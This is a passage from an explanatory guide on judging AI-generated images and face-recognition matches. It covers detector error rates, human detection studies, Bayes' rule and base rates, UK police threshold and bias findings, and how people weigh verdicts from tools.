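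Llama 3.2 caught the most fake documents in Yang and colleagues' test because it called nearly everything fake. Hive was clearly the best tool there and seems to be the strongest in Ali's test as well, but it still missed a quarter of the fake documents. Earlier researchers had measured its accuracy at 98% on artwork and 100% on a set of 200 images. The two 2026 tests used different pictures, so they don't contradict those results, but anyone who had bought Hive because of the 100% score would have trusted it too much when it judged an image to be real.

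All three tools tested on posts from X did poorly, probably in part because of the faulty labels and the years of recompressed copies among real posts. Differences between rows of one test are more reliable than differences between tests. Ali's genuine pictures are at least twelve years old, so Hive might flag some of 200 photographs from a current phone.

Using several tools together can help. Ali counted how many of five checks, the four detectors and the watermark reader, flagged each of his 400 images. Requiring one flag caught 98% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 28% of the photographs. Requiring two caught 91.5% and wrongly flagged 2%, and requiring three caught 69% and wrongly flagged none. Ali points out that a stricter threshold on a single detector also reduces false alarms but misses more fakes, and he didn't compare the two methods. So the test doesn't show that a desk needs five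 tools, because one with a better threshold might be enough.

### What people manage without help

A detector is worth using only if it adds something to what staff can already see. Li and colleagues also tested 192 people, who looked at pictures on a large high-resolution screen with no time limit and no internet access. One group saw everyday scenes, and the other saw news scenes such as wars, disasters and political events. Half the pictures were AI-made.

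The headline scores of 69% for everyday scenes and 60% for the news group are averages of two rounds, one before and one after participants studied a few labelled examples. Before studying the examples, they scored 65% and 55%, which is the baseline for a member of staff with no preparation.

People found fakes much harder to recognise than real pictures. Before seeing the examples, the news group recognised 84% of the original real photographs and 46% of the original fakes. Among pictures that had been through social media, they could hardly tell fakes from real ones, calling 23% of the fakes and 21% of the real pictures AI-made.

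The researchers then asked which way people leaned when they couldn't decide. In the everyday group 70% said "AI-generated", and in the news group 89% did. Their answers had leaned the other way. Over the two rounds, the news group called about 70% of the pictures real, when half were. Confidence ratings suggest this wasn't because people were rarely undecided, since they felt somewhat or very certain about only 52% of the original pictures and 23% of the re-digitised ones. How suspicious people say they are is evidently a poor guide to how they judge a picture, just as trust in a detector was a poor guide to whether people followed it in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

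People did much better in a more recent study with an easier task. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, had 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 judge 20 portraits each in an online test between August 2025 and January 2026, and average accuracy was 85.2%. The pool held 70 real photographs and 140 portraits made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, so somebody who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. The portraits also showed single faces and hadn't been through the treatment Li and colleagues gave their pictures. The result suggests people can learn what one year's AI portraits look like, but it is weak evidence of how well they would judge a forwarded picture of a flood.

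People also differ widely from the average. Among those who took the test on a phone, accuracy was 0.61 percentage points lower for each additional year of age, or about 18 points over 30 years. On a computer, it was 0.23 points lower per year, or about 7 points over 30 years. Participants chose their own device, so the screen may not be the cause of the difference, but an editor still has reason not to judge a doubtful picture on a phone.

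Asking more colleagues doesn't reliably correct one person's mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' test of false documents, a majority vote of human judges caught 63% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 27% of the real ones (d′ = 0.94). Soprano and colleagues collected ten judgements on each of 96 videos and found that pooling them made the results more stable but couldn't catch manipulations that most people had missed.

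On those documents, Hive was far better than the human vote and GPT-5.4 was slightly worse, so whether a tool is worth using depends on the tool. All these people had only the picture to work from. An editor can also phone the hospital, so the value of a detector in a newsroom is what it adds to checks like that.

### Testing a tool on local pictures

No published test uses the pictures that one particular desk receives, but a small local test can fill much of the gap.

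1. Collect at least 100 genuine photographs whose origin somebody has confirmed, and at least 100 AI pictures of similar subjects made with current generators. Pick the genuine ones at random from recent submissions.
2. Send all of them by the routes that readers use, including messaging apps and screenshots. Put genuine photographs with AI edits in a separate group, and decide beforehand whether the tool ought to flag them.
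3. Have staff judge each picture before they see the tool's result. Then run the tool at the threshold the desk will use in practice.
4. Count the missed fakes and the wrongly flagged photographs separately, for the tool and for the staff.

Random selection matters because an unrepresentative set of test photographs can give a misleading error rate. In Ali's test, the open-source ensemble wrongly flagged 110 of the 2,000 photographs, or 5.5%. Among the 200 photographs he also ran through Hive, the ensemble wrongly flagged 22, or 11%. A random 200 would contain about 11 such errors and very rarely 22, so the smaller set was probably not typical of the larger one. A desk that tested the ensemble only on those 200 would have thought it wrongly flagged photographs twice as often as it did.

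If the tool wrongly flags none of the 100 genuine photographs, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. A tool with a false positive rate of p has a (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ chance of getting through 100 genuine photographs without an error. That chance is 37% for a rate of 1%, just under 5% for a rate of 3%, and about 0.6% for a rate of 5%. The 3% limit follows the usual convention of ruling out only those rates that would produce so good a result less than 5% of the time.

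When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of pictures gives an approximate upper limit on the true error rate. With no errors in 200 pictures, the rate could still be about 1.5%, and it takes about 300 pictures without an error to bring the limit down to 1%. Ali gives 1.83% for 200 because he uses a slightly stricter convention that also allows for a lower limit. By that convention, the limit for 100 is 3.6%. The range is wider when errors do occur. If 5 out of 100 photographs are wrongly flagged, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could be about 10%.

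The same calculation applies to the fakes. If the tool catches all 100, it might still miss up to 3% of such pictures, and that limit holds only for pictures like those in the test. Twenty frames of one flood by one photographer should count as closer to one picture than to twenty. A new generator, an update to the detector or a change in how a messaging app compresses images can make the result outdated, so the desk should keep the files, add pictures from each major new generator, and repeat the test.

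## Turning a verdict into a probability

Suppose the local test showed that the desk's detector catches 90% of AI pictures and wrongly flags 3% of genuine ones, and the detector has now flagged the flood photograph. The probability that the photograph is fake also depends on what share of the pictures reaching the desk are fake. The 3% error rate doesn't make the photograph 97% likely to be fake, because it is the share of genuine pictures that the detector flags, not the share of flagged pictures that are genuine.

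If 1% of the pictures are fake, 10,000 pictures contain 100 fakes and 9,900 genuine photographs. The detector flags 90 of the fakes and 297 of the genuine photographs, so 90 of its 387 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 23%. If 20% of the pictures are fake, the detector flags 1,800 of the 2,000 fakes and 240 of the 8,000 genuine photographs, so 88% of its flags are correct.

This calculation is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. With b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false positive rate:

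probability that a flagged picture is fake = (h × b) ÷ (h × b + f × (1 − b))

The rule divides the correct flags by all the flags. The table applies it to this detector and to a worse one that also catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 30% of genuine pictures.

| Share of pictures that are fake | Flag correct, 3% false positives | Flag correct, 30% false positives | Clean result correct, 3% false positives | Clean result correct, 30% false positives |
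|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 88% | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| 50% | 97% | 75% | 91% | 88% |

The clean results in the top row look very reliable mainly because 99% of those pictures were genuine before anyone ran the detector, which added very little.

The editor has to estimate the base rate of fakes among the pictures the desk checks. A desk that runs every reader's picture through the detector will have a lower base rate than one that checks only the pictures that look odd. Staff can get a rough figure by tracing a few hundred past submissions to their source and counting the fakes, though a major flood may attract more fakes than an ordinary week. The editor can do the calculation with a low guess and a high one, and if both lead to the same decision, there is no need for a better estimate.

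A false positive rate of zero should never go into the formula, because every flag would then come out as certainly correct. If the detector wrongly flagged none of 100 test photographs, its true false positive rate could still be 3%, so that is the cautious figure to use.

### Odds, and a second opinion

The same rule is easier to use with odds. A 1% chance of being fake is odds of 1 to 99, and a 20% chance is 1 to 4. When the detector flags a picture, the editor multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false positive rate. For the better detector that is 90 ÷ 3 = 30. Odds of 1 to 99 become 30 to 99, or 23%, and odds of 1 to 4 become 30 to 4, or 88%. The detector passes 10% of fakes and 97% of genuine pictures, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 10 ÷ 97, which cuts the odds to about a tenth.

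A likelihood ratio puts the tools from the last section on one scale. The table uses their published error rates.

| Tool and test | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Flag correct if 1% are fake | Flag correct if 20% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive, false documents (Yang and colleagues) | 84 | 46% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, false documents (Yang and colleagues) | 17 | 15% | 81% |
| GPT-5-mini, posts on X (Chrysidis and colleagues) | 3.6 | 4% | 48% |
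| RINE, posts on X from late 2025 (Chrysidis and colleagues) | 1.3 | 1% | 24% |

Hive's ratio is much less certain than it looks because it rests on four wrongly flagged documents out of 450. Allowing for chance, the true ratio could be anywhere from 33 to 300.

Odds also make it easy to add a second piece of evidence. Suppose the editor phones the hospital, and the switchboard denies any flood. If operators would deny it 90% of the time when the picture is fake and 3% of the time when it is genuine (because a new operator hasn't heard about the flood, for example), the denial's likelihood ratio is also 30. The two ratios multiply to 900. At a desk where 1% of pictures are fake, the odds that this one is fake rise from 1:99 to 900:99. The probability is 23% after the flag and 90% after the call.

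Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the two sources make their mistakes independently. An operator's ignorance has nothing to do with the pixels, but a second detector trained on similar pictures is likely to misjudge the same photographs as the first. Its likelihood ratio should therefore be measured on pictures the first has already flagged. Suppose it flags 95% of the fakes that the first one caught and half of the genuine photographs that the first one wrongly flagged. Its likelihood ratio on those pictures is 95 ÷ 50 = 1.9, although on its own it might be exactly as accurate as the first. A second flag then raises the probability from 23% to 37%. If the second detector is the same software under another brand, the ratio is 1 and the probability doesn't change.

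A desk can measure this by running both tools on its own test pictures and counting how many of the photographs that one tool wrongly flags are also flagged by the other. It needs a large test set because a good detector wrongly flags few photographs.

### Searching a million faces

Face search adds a complication because each search makes a very large number of comparisons. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) often measures face recognition software at a cut-off that lets through one false match in a million comparisons. According to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, developers who want to join NIST's test of searches from 30 November 2026 must first show that their software misses no more than 2.5% of true pairs at that cut-off. About three in ten of the algorithms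 with a published result miss more than that. NIST will still test searches separately, because software that compares two pictures well may not search well.

A false match rate of one in a million is negligible when a phone checks its owner's face. At that rate, when police compare a picture of a burglar with a million stored faces, they should expect one false match on average, even if the burglar isn't on file. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

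Suppose the burglar is on file in half of all searches and the software always finds him when he is. A hundred searches would then return 50 correct matches and about 100 wrong ones, so only one match in three would be the right person.

The 63% figure holds only if the comparisons are independent, and they aren't quite. Every comparison in a search uses the same picture of the burglar. If that picture is blurred, or his face is a common type, it may resemble dozens of stored faces, while a distinctive face may resemble none. False matches therefore cluster in some searches, so fewer than 63% of searches return at least one. The average is still one false match per search, because it doesn't depend on independence.

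A test of Corsight, software that Essex Police use to scan passers-by, shows the effect of the collection's size. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* gives Corsight's false positive rate as one in 5,700 with 18,000 faces on the watchlist and one in 57,000 with 1,800 faces. The watchlist size and the rate both differ by exactly a factor of ten, so the testers may have calculated one rate from the other.

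Police can offset the extra false matches from searching a big collection by setting a stricter cut-off, if the pictures are good enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the best system in NIST's test, searching 1.6 million police mugshots with another mugshot, returned a false match in about one search in 300, or about one in 500 million comparisons, and missed one true match in 2,000. Security camera pictures are much harder to match. Even kiosk photographs raised the best mugshot system's miss rate about eighteenfold.

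A tool can also have a high predictive value when its targets are very rare, if its false positive rate is low enough. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts (99.5%) from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, which implies that the cameras scanned about three million faces and correctly flagged roughly one in 1,600. If the false positive rate had been even 1%, there would have been about 30,000 false alerts, and only about 6% of alerts would have been correct.

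### How sure is sure enough

A probability doesn't settle what to do. That also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the picture is fake. If the editor acts as though it is fake, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive, since the action is a mistake only if the picture is genuine. If the editor doesn't act, the expected cost is p times the cost of a false negative. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

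p > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

Suppose an editor is deciding whether to publicly accuse the sender of faking the flood, and thinks a false accusation is nine times as bad as letting a faker go unnamed. The threshold for accusing is then a probability of 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%, that the picture is fake. At a desk where 20% of pictures are fake, a flag from the better detector raises the probability to only 88%, just below the threshold. At a desk where half are fake, it raises the probability to 97%, which is enough.

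A flag can justify holding a photograph back without justifying an accusation against the person who sent it. An editor who thinks publishing a fake is four times as bad as dropping a genuine picture should hold anything with more than a 20% chance of being fake. Even where only 1% of pictures are fake, a flag raises that chance to 23%, which is enough to hold the picture.

The rule assumes that correct decisions do no harm and that there are only two options. An editor can often do something less risky, such as phoning the hospital, and when the probability is near the threshold, a call usually helps more than refining the calculation. Deciding how much worse one error is than the other is also a moral judgement, and the people who make it may not be the ones harmed. Publishing a fake harms the newspaper and its readers, while a false accusation mainly harms the person who sent the image.

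### The British police threshold

Whoever sets the threshold on a shared tool makes this judgement for everyone who uses it. British police forces argued over such a setting in 2024, and the dispute became public in December 2025.

Police forces search the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They compare a picture from a security camera, phone or doorbell with about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. A trained operator and then an investigating officer are supposed to check the candidate matches. The software is from Cognitec and dates from 2020.

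The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a facial recognition test commissioned by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The laboratory searched about 180,000 custody photographs for matches to photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. The collection included another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where any face returned above the threshold was a false positive.

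| Threshold | Person found, all groups | False positives, all groups | False positives, white people | False positives, Asian people | False positives, Black people | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
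| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80 the rate for Black men was 0.4%, so nearly all of the excess for Black people came from searches for women. Searches for people under 42 also produced more false positives than searches for older people.

Because the error rates differ between groups, a match is more reliable for some people than for others. Suppose one in ten of the people searched for is on file. At a threshold of 0.80, a match would be correct about 99.6% of the time for a white person and about 53% of the time for a Black woman.

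The ratios between groups are rough. The test included 60 Black women, so their actual rate of false positives at a threshold of 0.80 could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The rate for white women was 0.1%, with an equally large margin of error. But chance can't plausibly explain the whole gap. The volunteers' photographs were sharper than most security camera pictures, and the test collection was about a hundredth the size of the real one, so false positives at any threshold are probably more common in practice.

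These errors endanger the people in the database, because a false positive can make one of them a suspect. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the picture. The laboratory calculated who would wrongly come top of the list, at a threshold of 0.70, if the mix of people in police search pictures matched the mix of people arrested. Asian men made up 27% of these wrong candidates, though they were about 7% of the people arrested. The real imbalance may differ, because the test collection held equal numbers from each group and the police database doesn't.

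Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, from internal documents, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias. The share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later inspection, dates both the announcement to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024.

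At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% means about 10,000 more searches came back empty each month. Whether that was a loss depends on how many of the missing matches were correct, and neither side has published a figure. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct results by only 7 points, which suggests that many of the missing matches were wrong. But poor pictures lower the scores of true matches too, so the higher threshold may have removed far more correct matches from searches using security camera pictures. The inspectors found that it had reduced both correct and incorrect matches.

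The test figures at least show the effect of lowering the threshold. Going from 0.90 to 0.80 finds about 7 more of every 100 people who are on file and adds about 3 false positives for every 100 who aren't. If half of the people police search for are on file, that is worthwhile as long as a false lead does less than about two and a half times as much harm as a missed suspect. Going on to 0.75 finds only about 0.5 more per 100 on file and adds about 10 false positives per 100 who aren't, so on the same assumption it is worthwhile only if a false lead does less than about a twentieth as much harm as a miss.

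The balance also varies by group. For Black women, moving from 0.90 to 0.80 finds 9.3 more people per 100 and adds 9.9 false positives. For white people, it finds 7.4 more and adds 0.04.

The case for a low threshold is that a false lead does little harm when trained people check it, while a miss may leave a dangerous person free. The higher threshold, 0.90, also had its own unequal effect, with the software finding 97.9% of Asian people on file, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people. But false leads do little harm only if the checks work. HMICFRS, the inspectorate, said in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* in November 2026 that some less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to corroborate a match. Inspectors couldn't establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, which a later section covers.

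The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. According to the Home Office's own summary, the software at its operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is on file. This suggests a threshold of 0.80 or below, because the hit rate in the laboratory's table reaches 99% only in that range, where false positives differ sharply between groups.

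Outsiders learned of this late. Hanson (2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament titled *Biometrics*, states that ministers knew of the bias in October 2024 and that the Home Office received the final report in April 2025. The Home Office published the report that December. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, called it disappointing that nobody had told it earlier.

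In December 2025 the Home Office promised trials of a replacement algorithm early in 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says the algorithm will be available to forces "from next year". It also announces a law on police face recognition, an independent watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force using the technology, and compulsory independent testing for bias. It describes the new algorithm as "without bias", but the earlier summary claimed only that it can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. The old software does well by that standard too, since at a setting of 0.85 its false positive rates didn't differ significantly between groups in the laboratory's test. A buyer therefore needs to know which setting the seller tested and whether the police will use it.

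### Differences between groups in other software

The British results fit a wider pattern. In NIST's tests of high-quality photographs, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists in figures current to March 2025, miss rates varied fairly little between groups, but false match rates varied a great deal. Among the ten best systems, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35.

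The top system produced a false match in about one in 15,000 comparisons for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Police comparing a picture of a woman from the second group with pictures of 100 other women from that group should expect about two false matches.

NIST's extreme ratios are noisy because they divide one small, uncertain number by another. Differences between countries in cameras, lighting and how often photographs are mislabelled could also widen the gaps. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the federation that in practice his firm finds a difference of about 1.5 times between racial groups. He has a commercial interest in reporting a small difference, and the federation cites no published data for his figure. The British test supports a much larger difference, at least for older software at a low threshold.

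Newer versions are more accurate. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec's false match rate for older West African women in NIST's tests fell from 1.9% in 2018 to 0.5% in 2024. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* indicates that demographic differences remained in NIST's results of 1 September 2026. A police force can't assume that a supplier's latest results apply to its installed version.

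### Why "93%" may not mean 93%

A figure such as "93% match" or "93% AI-generated" often isn't a probability, so it can't replace this arithmetic. In face search, it usually measures how similar two pictures are. The National Physical Laboratory points out that such scores depend on the algorithm, and that thresholds for different algorithms aren't directly comparable. Essex Police appear to have overlooked this when they said they would set their Corsight software at "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally. Campaigners pointed out that the figure came from a test of another company's product.

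Amazon's Rekognition software has a setting that the company calls a confidence threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, compared photographs of members of Congress with a collection of mugshots at the default threshold of 80%. It reported that the software wrongly matched 28 members to other people, each with a score of at least 80%. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 99%. That would have reduced the number of false matches, but a wrong match can also score 99% or higher. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, reports that the inspectorate found some officers treating such scores as entirely accurate.

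Some makers calibrate their scores, but even then a score is accurate only for pictures like those used in the calibration. Suppose a maker tested its detector on equal numbers of fake and genuine pictures, and 93% of the pictures that scored 93% were fake. The test began at even odds and those pictures had odds of 93 to 7 of being fake, so the likelihood ratio is about 13. If 20% of the pictures someone checks are fake, a picture that scores 93% has about a 77% chance of being fake, and that chance drops to about 12% if only 1% are fake.

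A tally like the one described earlier shows how often pictures with a given score turn out to be fake at a particular desk, though a small tally gives only a rough estimate. If 24 of 40 pictures that scored between 90% and 95% turn out to be fake, a new picture in that range has an estimated 60% chance of being fake, give or take about 15 points.

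## How people weigh a verdict against their own eyes

By the time a detector flags the flood photograph, the editor has usually looked at it and formed an opinion. Bayes' rule shows how much the flag should change that opinion. To measure how much it actually does, psychologists show people pictures with a verdict beside each one and count how often their answers agree with it. In several of these experiments, the researchers write the verdicts themselves instead of using a real tool, so that they can set the error rate.

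### Verdicts that were right half the time

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, recruited 295 people online and showed each one 80 faces, 40 real and 40 synthesised by AI. A card beside each face gave a prediction of whether it was real or synthetic. Some participants read that the predictions came from people, and others that they came from AI. The researchers made up all the predictions, and half were wrong for each kind of face, so the cards gave no useful information.

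Participants classified 66% of the faces correctly, compared with a 67% baseline from an earlier study. On average, they agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.3 of the 40 incorrect ones. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful.

People's higher agreement with the correct predictions doesn't show that they could tell which predictions were correct. Someone who never looked at the cards would also agree with the correct ones more often, simply by getting most faces right. At 67% accuracy, that person would agree with about 26.8 of the correct predictions and 13.2 of the incorrect ones. The guidance therefore added about 3.5 agreements when it was right and 4.1 when it was wrong. Because these effects were about equal, accuracy hardly changed.

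The researchers' reading has some merit. Without guidance, people would have misjudged about 13 of the 40 faces, and a correct prediction could help only with those. An incorrect prediction could do harm only on the remaining 27 or so. By these figures, the guidance corrected 27% of the mistakes people would have made and spoiled 15% of their right answers. People may have deferred to the guidance more readily when they were unsure, and been unsure more often when they were wrong.

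But this depends on the baseline, which the experiment couldn't confirm because it had no group without guidance. The researchers chose faces that 64% to 84% of earlier participants had classified correctly, and average accuracy on those faces was 71% to 73%, according to their table. The table below repeats the calculation with a baseline of 72%.

| Assumed accuracy without guidance | Agreements added, 40 correct predictions | Agreements added, 40 incorrect predictions | Change in right answers out of 80 |
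|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 3.5 | 4.1 | −0.6 |
| 72% | 1.5 | 6.1 | −4.6 |

By the second measure, the guidance made people worse, and they followed it more when it was wrong. The true effect may lie between the two, because faces picked for scoring well in one test tend to score a little lower in the next. *Interacting with fallible AI* describes a design that avoids this problem by having participants classify the same images twice, alone in one session and then with mock AI advice in another.

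When predictions are right half the time, their influence can be measured without a baseline, because a person who ignores them will agree with about 40 out of 80 regardless of skill. Participants agreed with 47.6, so these worthless predictions changed roughly one answer in ten.

The guidance even seems to have influenced people who thought they had ignored it. Participants who said they read it but did not use it agreed with 43.5 predictions, more than chance would explain. Those who said they always used it agreed with only 49.7. The first group got 70% of the faces right and the second 62%, but this may be partly because people who are good at spotting synthetic faces feel less need of help. If a newsroom asks its staff how much they use the detector, their answers will only loosely match what they do.

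### Advice from people, advice from AI

Participants agreed with 48.4 of the predictions that supposedly came from AI and 46.9 of those that supposedly came from people, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, did find a difference in a text experiment. Students estimated how much of a news article a person had written, and could revise their answer after seeing an estimate from ChatGPT or from fellow students. They gave more weight to ChatGPT than to other students, and also more weight to linguistic experts than to other students. Their answers improved mainly when they relied on good advice. Perhaps the weight people give to advice depends on whether they have reason to think the adviser knows more than they do. Pearson and colleagues' participants had little reason to think so of either source.

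In the same experiment, people with more favourable attitudes to AI did perform worse with AI guidance. After classifying the faces, participants rated statements such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" on a five-point scale. Among those with AI guidance, each extra point in AI's favour went with a d′ 0.19 lower (the average was 0.87), or roughly 3 or 4 percentage points less accuracy. The researchers found no such effect among people with human guidance, and suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people.

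That claim goes beyond what the data support. An effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when it is about the same size in both. And if enthusiasts did worse because they followed the AI too readily, they should have agreed with it more often, but there was no detectable difference.

The paper obscures this last point by misreading one of its own measures. The criterion c measures how far people lean towards agreeing with the card, but the paper describes it as a bias towards answering "real". The paper counts a right answer beside a correct prediction as a hit and a wrong answer beside an incorrect prediction as a false alarm, and in both cases the person has agreed with the card. Calculating c from the average agreement counts gives −0.26, close to the published −0.28. Attitudes to AI had no significant effect on c, while people who trusted other people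 more leaned slightly further towards agreeing.

People who liked AI were worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, but not noticeably more likely to follow the predictions. They may simply be worse at spotting AI-generated faces. *Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images* also found that people who trusted AI-generated answers more were worse at distinguishing real results of dental treatment from AI-enhanced ones.

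### "Real" from a tool that over-flags

Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment with faces and invented verdicts. Their participants trusted a supposed detector with 3% false positives hardly more than one with 30%. The questionnaire may partly explain this result. For example, participants had to answer whether a person must trust the system if most other users do, though they knew nothing about other users.

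The table shows how often people followed each kind of verdict. Half the participants had first read about deepfake kidnapping frauds and cyberbullying, to make them more aware of the risks.

| Participants | Verdict | Followed, 3% tool | Followed, 30% tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not read about harms | "Real" | 67% | 74% |
| Had not read about harms | "Synthetic" | 59% | 53% |
| Had read about harms | "Real" | 70% | 72% |
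| Had read about harms | "Synthetic" | 57% | 63% |

People followed "real" verdicts more than "synthetic" ones throughout, but that doesn't show that they found the "real" verdicts more convincing. Someone who ignores the verdicts and calls 55% of the faces real will agree with 55% of the "real" verdicts and 45% of the "synthetic" ones. Li and colleagues' participants, who had no tool, also called far more pictures real than they should have.

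The first row is harder to explain. Zhou and colleagues suggest people inferred that a tool that flagged pictures so readily would rarely miss a fake. They weren't told how many fakes either tool missed, and the next table shows how much that number matters when half the pictures are fake.

| Assumption | False positive rate | Fakes caught | "Real" verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal detection rates | 3% | 90% | 90.7% |
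| Equal detection rates | 30% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Equal discriminability (d′ = 2) | 3% | 55% | 68% |
| Equal discriminability (d′ = 2) | 30% | 93% | 91% |

Suppose one tool wrongly flags 30% of genuine pictures as fake and another wrongly flags 3%. If they catch the same share of fakes, it is wrong to infer that the 30% tool's "real" verdict is more reliable. That tool clears fewer genuine pictures and just as many fakes, so a slightly larger share of the pictures it clears are fake. If the tools differ only in their thresholds, the inference is right, and the difference in reliability is large. The 30% tool's "real" is more reliable only if it misses less than about 72% as many fakes as the 3% tool (0.70 ÷ 0.97). If the 3% tool misses 10 fakes in 100, the 30% tool can miss no more than 7.

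Real detectors fit both patterns. In Ali's test, which had equal numbers of fakes and photographs, a clean result was right 52% of the time from Community Forensics, which flagged almost nothing, and 85% of the time from the open detector, which flagged far more images, including more real photographs. In Yang and colleagues' test of false documents, however, AI or Not produced more false positives than Hive and also missed more fakes, so its clean results were less reliable. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, ran five detectors on the same images and got results ranging from 27% to 93%. It thinks the tools have different thresholds. An editor needs a tool's miss rate as well as its false positive rate to tell which pattern applies.

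Zhou and colleagues' participants may also have made no inference about missed fakes. Those who hadn't read about the harms answered "real" more often with the 30% tool than with the 3% tool, whatever the verdict was. They did so for 74% rather than 67% of the faces the tool called real, and for 47% rather than 41% of those it called synthetic. Reading that a tool often mistakes real people for fakes may just make people readier to answer "real". Both explanations predict the same answers, so the experiment can't separate them.

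The instructions were also confusing. They illustrated the 30% false positive rate by saying that, of 100 photos the tool identified as fake, 30 were real. But that is the share of "fake" verdicts that are wrong, whereas the false positive rate is the share of real photos identified as fake. The instructions also described both tools as rarely mistaking real images for fakes. Anyone who believed this about the 30% tool would have concluded that most of its errors were missed fakes, and so should have trusted its "real" verdicts less.

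Participants who had read about the harms followed the 30% tool's "synthetic" verdicts more than the 3% tool's. That is hard to justify from the error rates, since a "synthetic" verdict from the 3% tool is better evidence unless that tool catches fewer than one fake in ten. The researchers suggest that people who are worried about deepfakes prefer a tool that errs on the side of caution. But the reading hadn't made people more worried, as they rated the risk at 4.78 out of 7 afterwards, compared with 4.90 among those who had read nothing.

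### The picture with no flag

Zhou and colleagues connect the popularity of "real" verdicts with the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some items make people believe the items without warnings. The term comes from research on fact-checked headlines, where readers seem to assume that a headline without a warning has passed a check. Every picture in this experiment had a verdict, so the experiment didn't test the effect directly.

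In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Labelling the AI images reduced belief in the false claims they accompanied. But it also made participants more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims that came with labelled AI images. They were treating a label about how a picture was made as evidence about whether the claim was true.

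A missing flag is good evidence that a picture is genuine only if someone ran the check. Suppose 20% of the pictures on a website are fake, and the site uses a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 3% of genuine pictures. If the site checks every picture, an unflagged one has a 2.5% chance of being fake. If it checks only one in ten, the chance is about 19%, close to the original 20%. Readers see an unlabelled picture in both cases. A picture desk can prevent this confusion among its own staff by recording "checked, nothing found" separately from "not checked".

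### Verdicts worth following

People can show good judgement about a tool only if its verdicts are informative. *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI* (Farooq and de Vreese, 2025) describes a University of Amsterdam experiment that used a real detector, Hive, and pictures it had judged correctly. The pictures had circulated online as disinformation or resembled pictures that had, and half were AI-generated. Each of 292 British adults saw ten pictures for ten seconds each, classified them as AI-generated or not, and rated their confidence. They then saw Hive's verdict, with a warning that such tools aren't 100% accurate, and could change their answer.

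Before seeing Hive's verdict, people recognised 67% of the less realistic AI pictures and 54% of the more realistic ones. After seeing it, they changed 34% of their answers in the less realistic set and 41% in the more realistic set, counting AI and other pictures together. These rates are close to their initial error rates on the AI pictures, which were 33% and 46%. If people were wrong about as often on the other pictures, and changed an answer only when Hive contradicted it, they changed most of the answers it contradicted.

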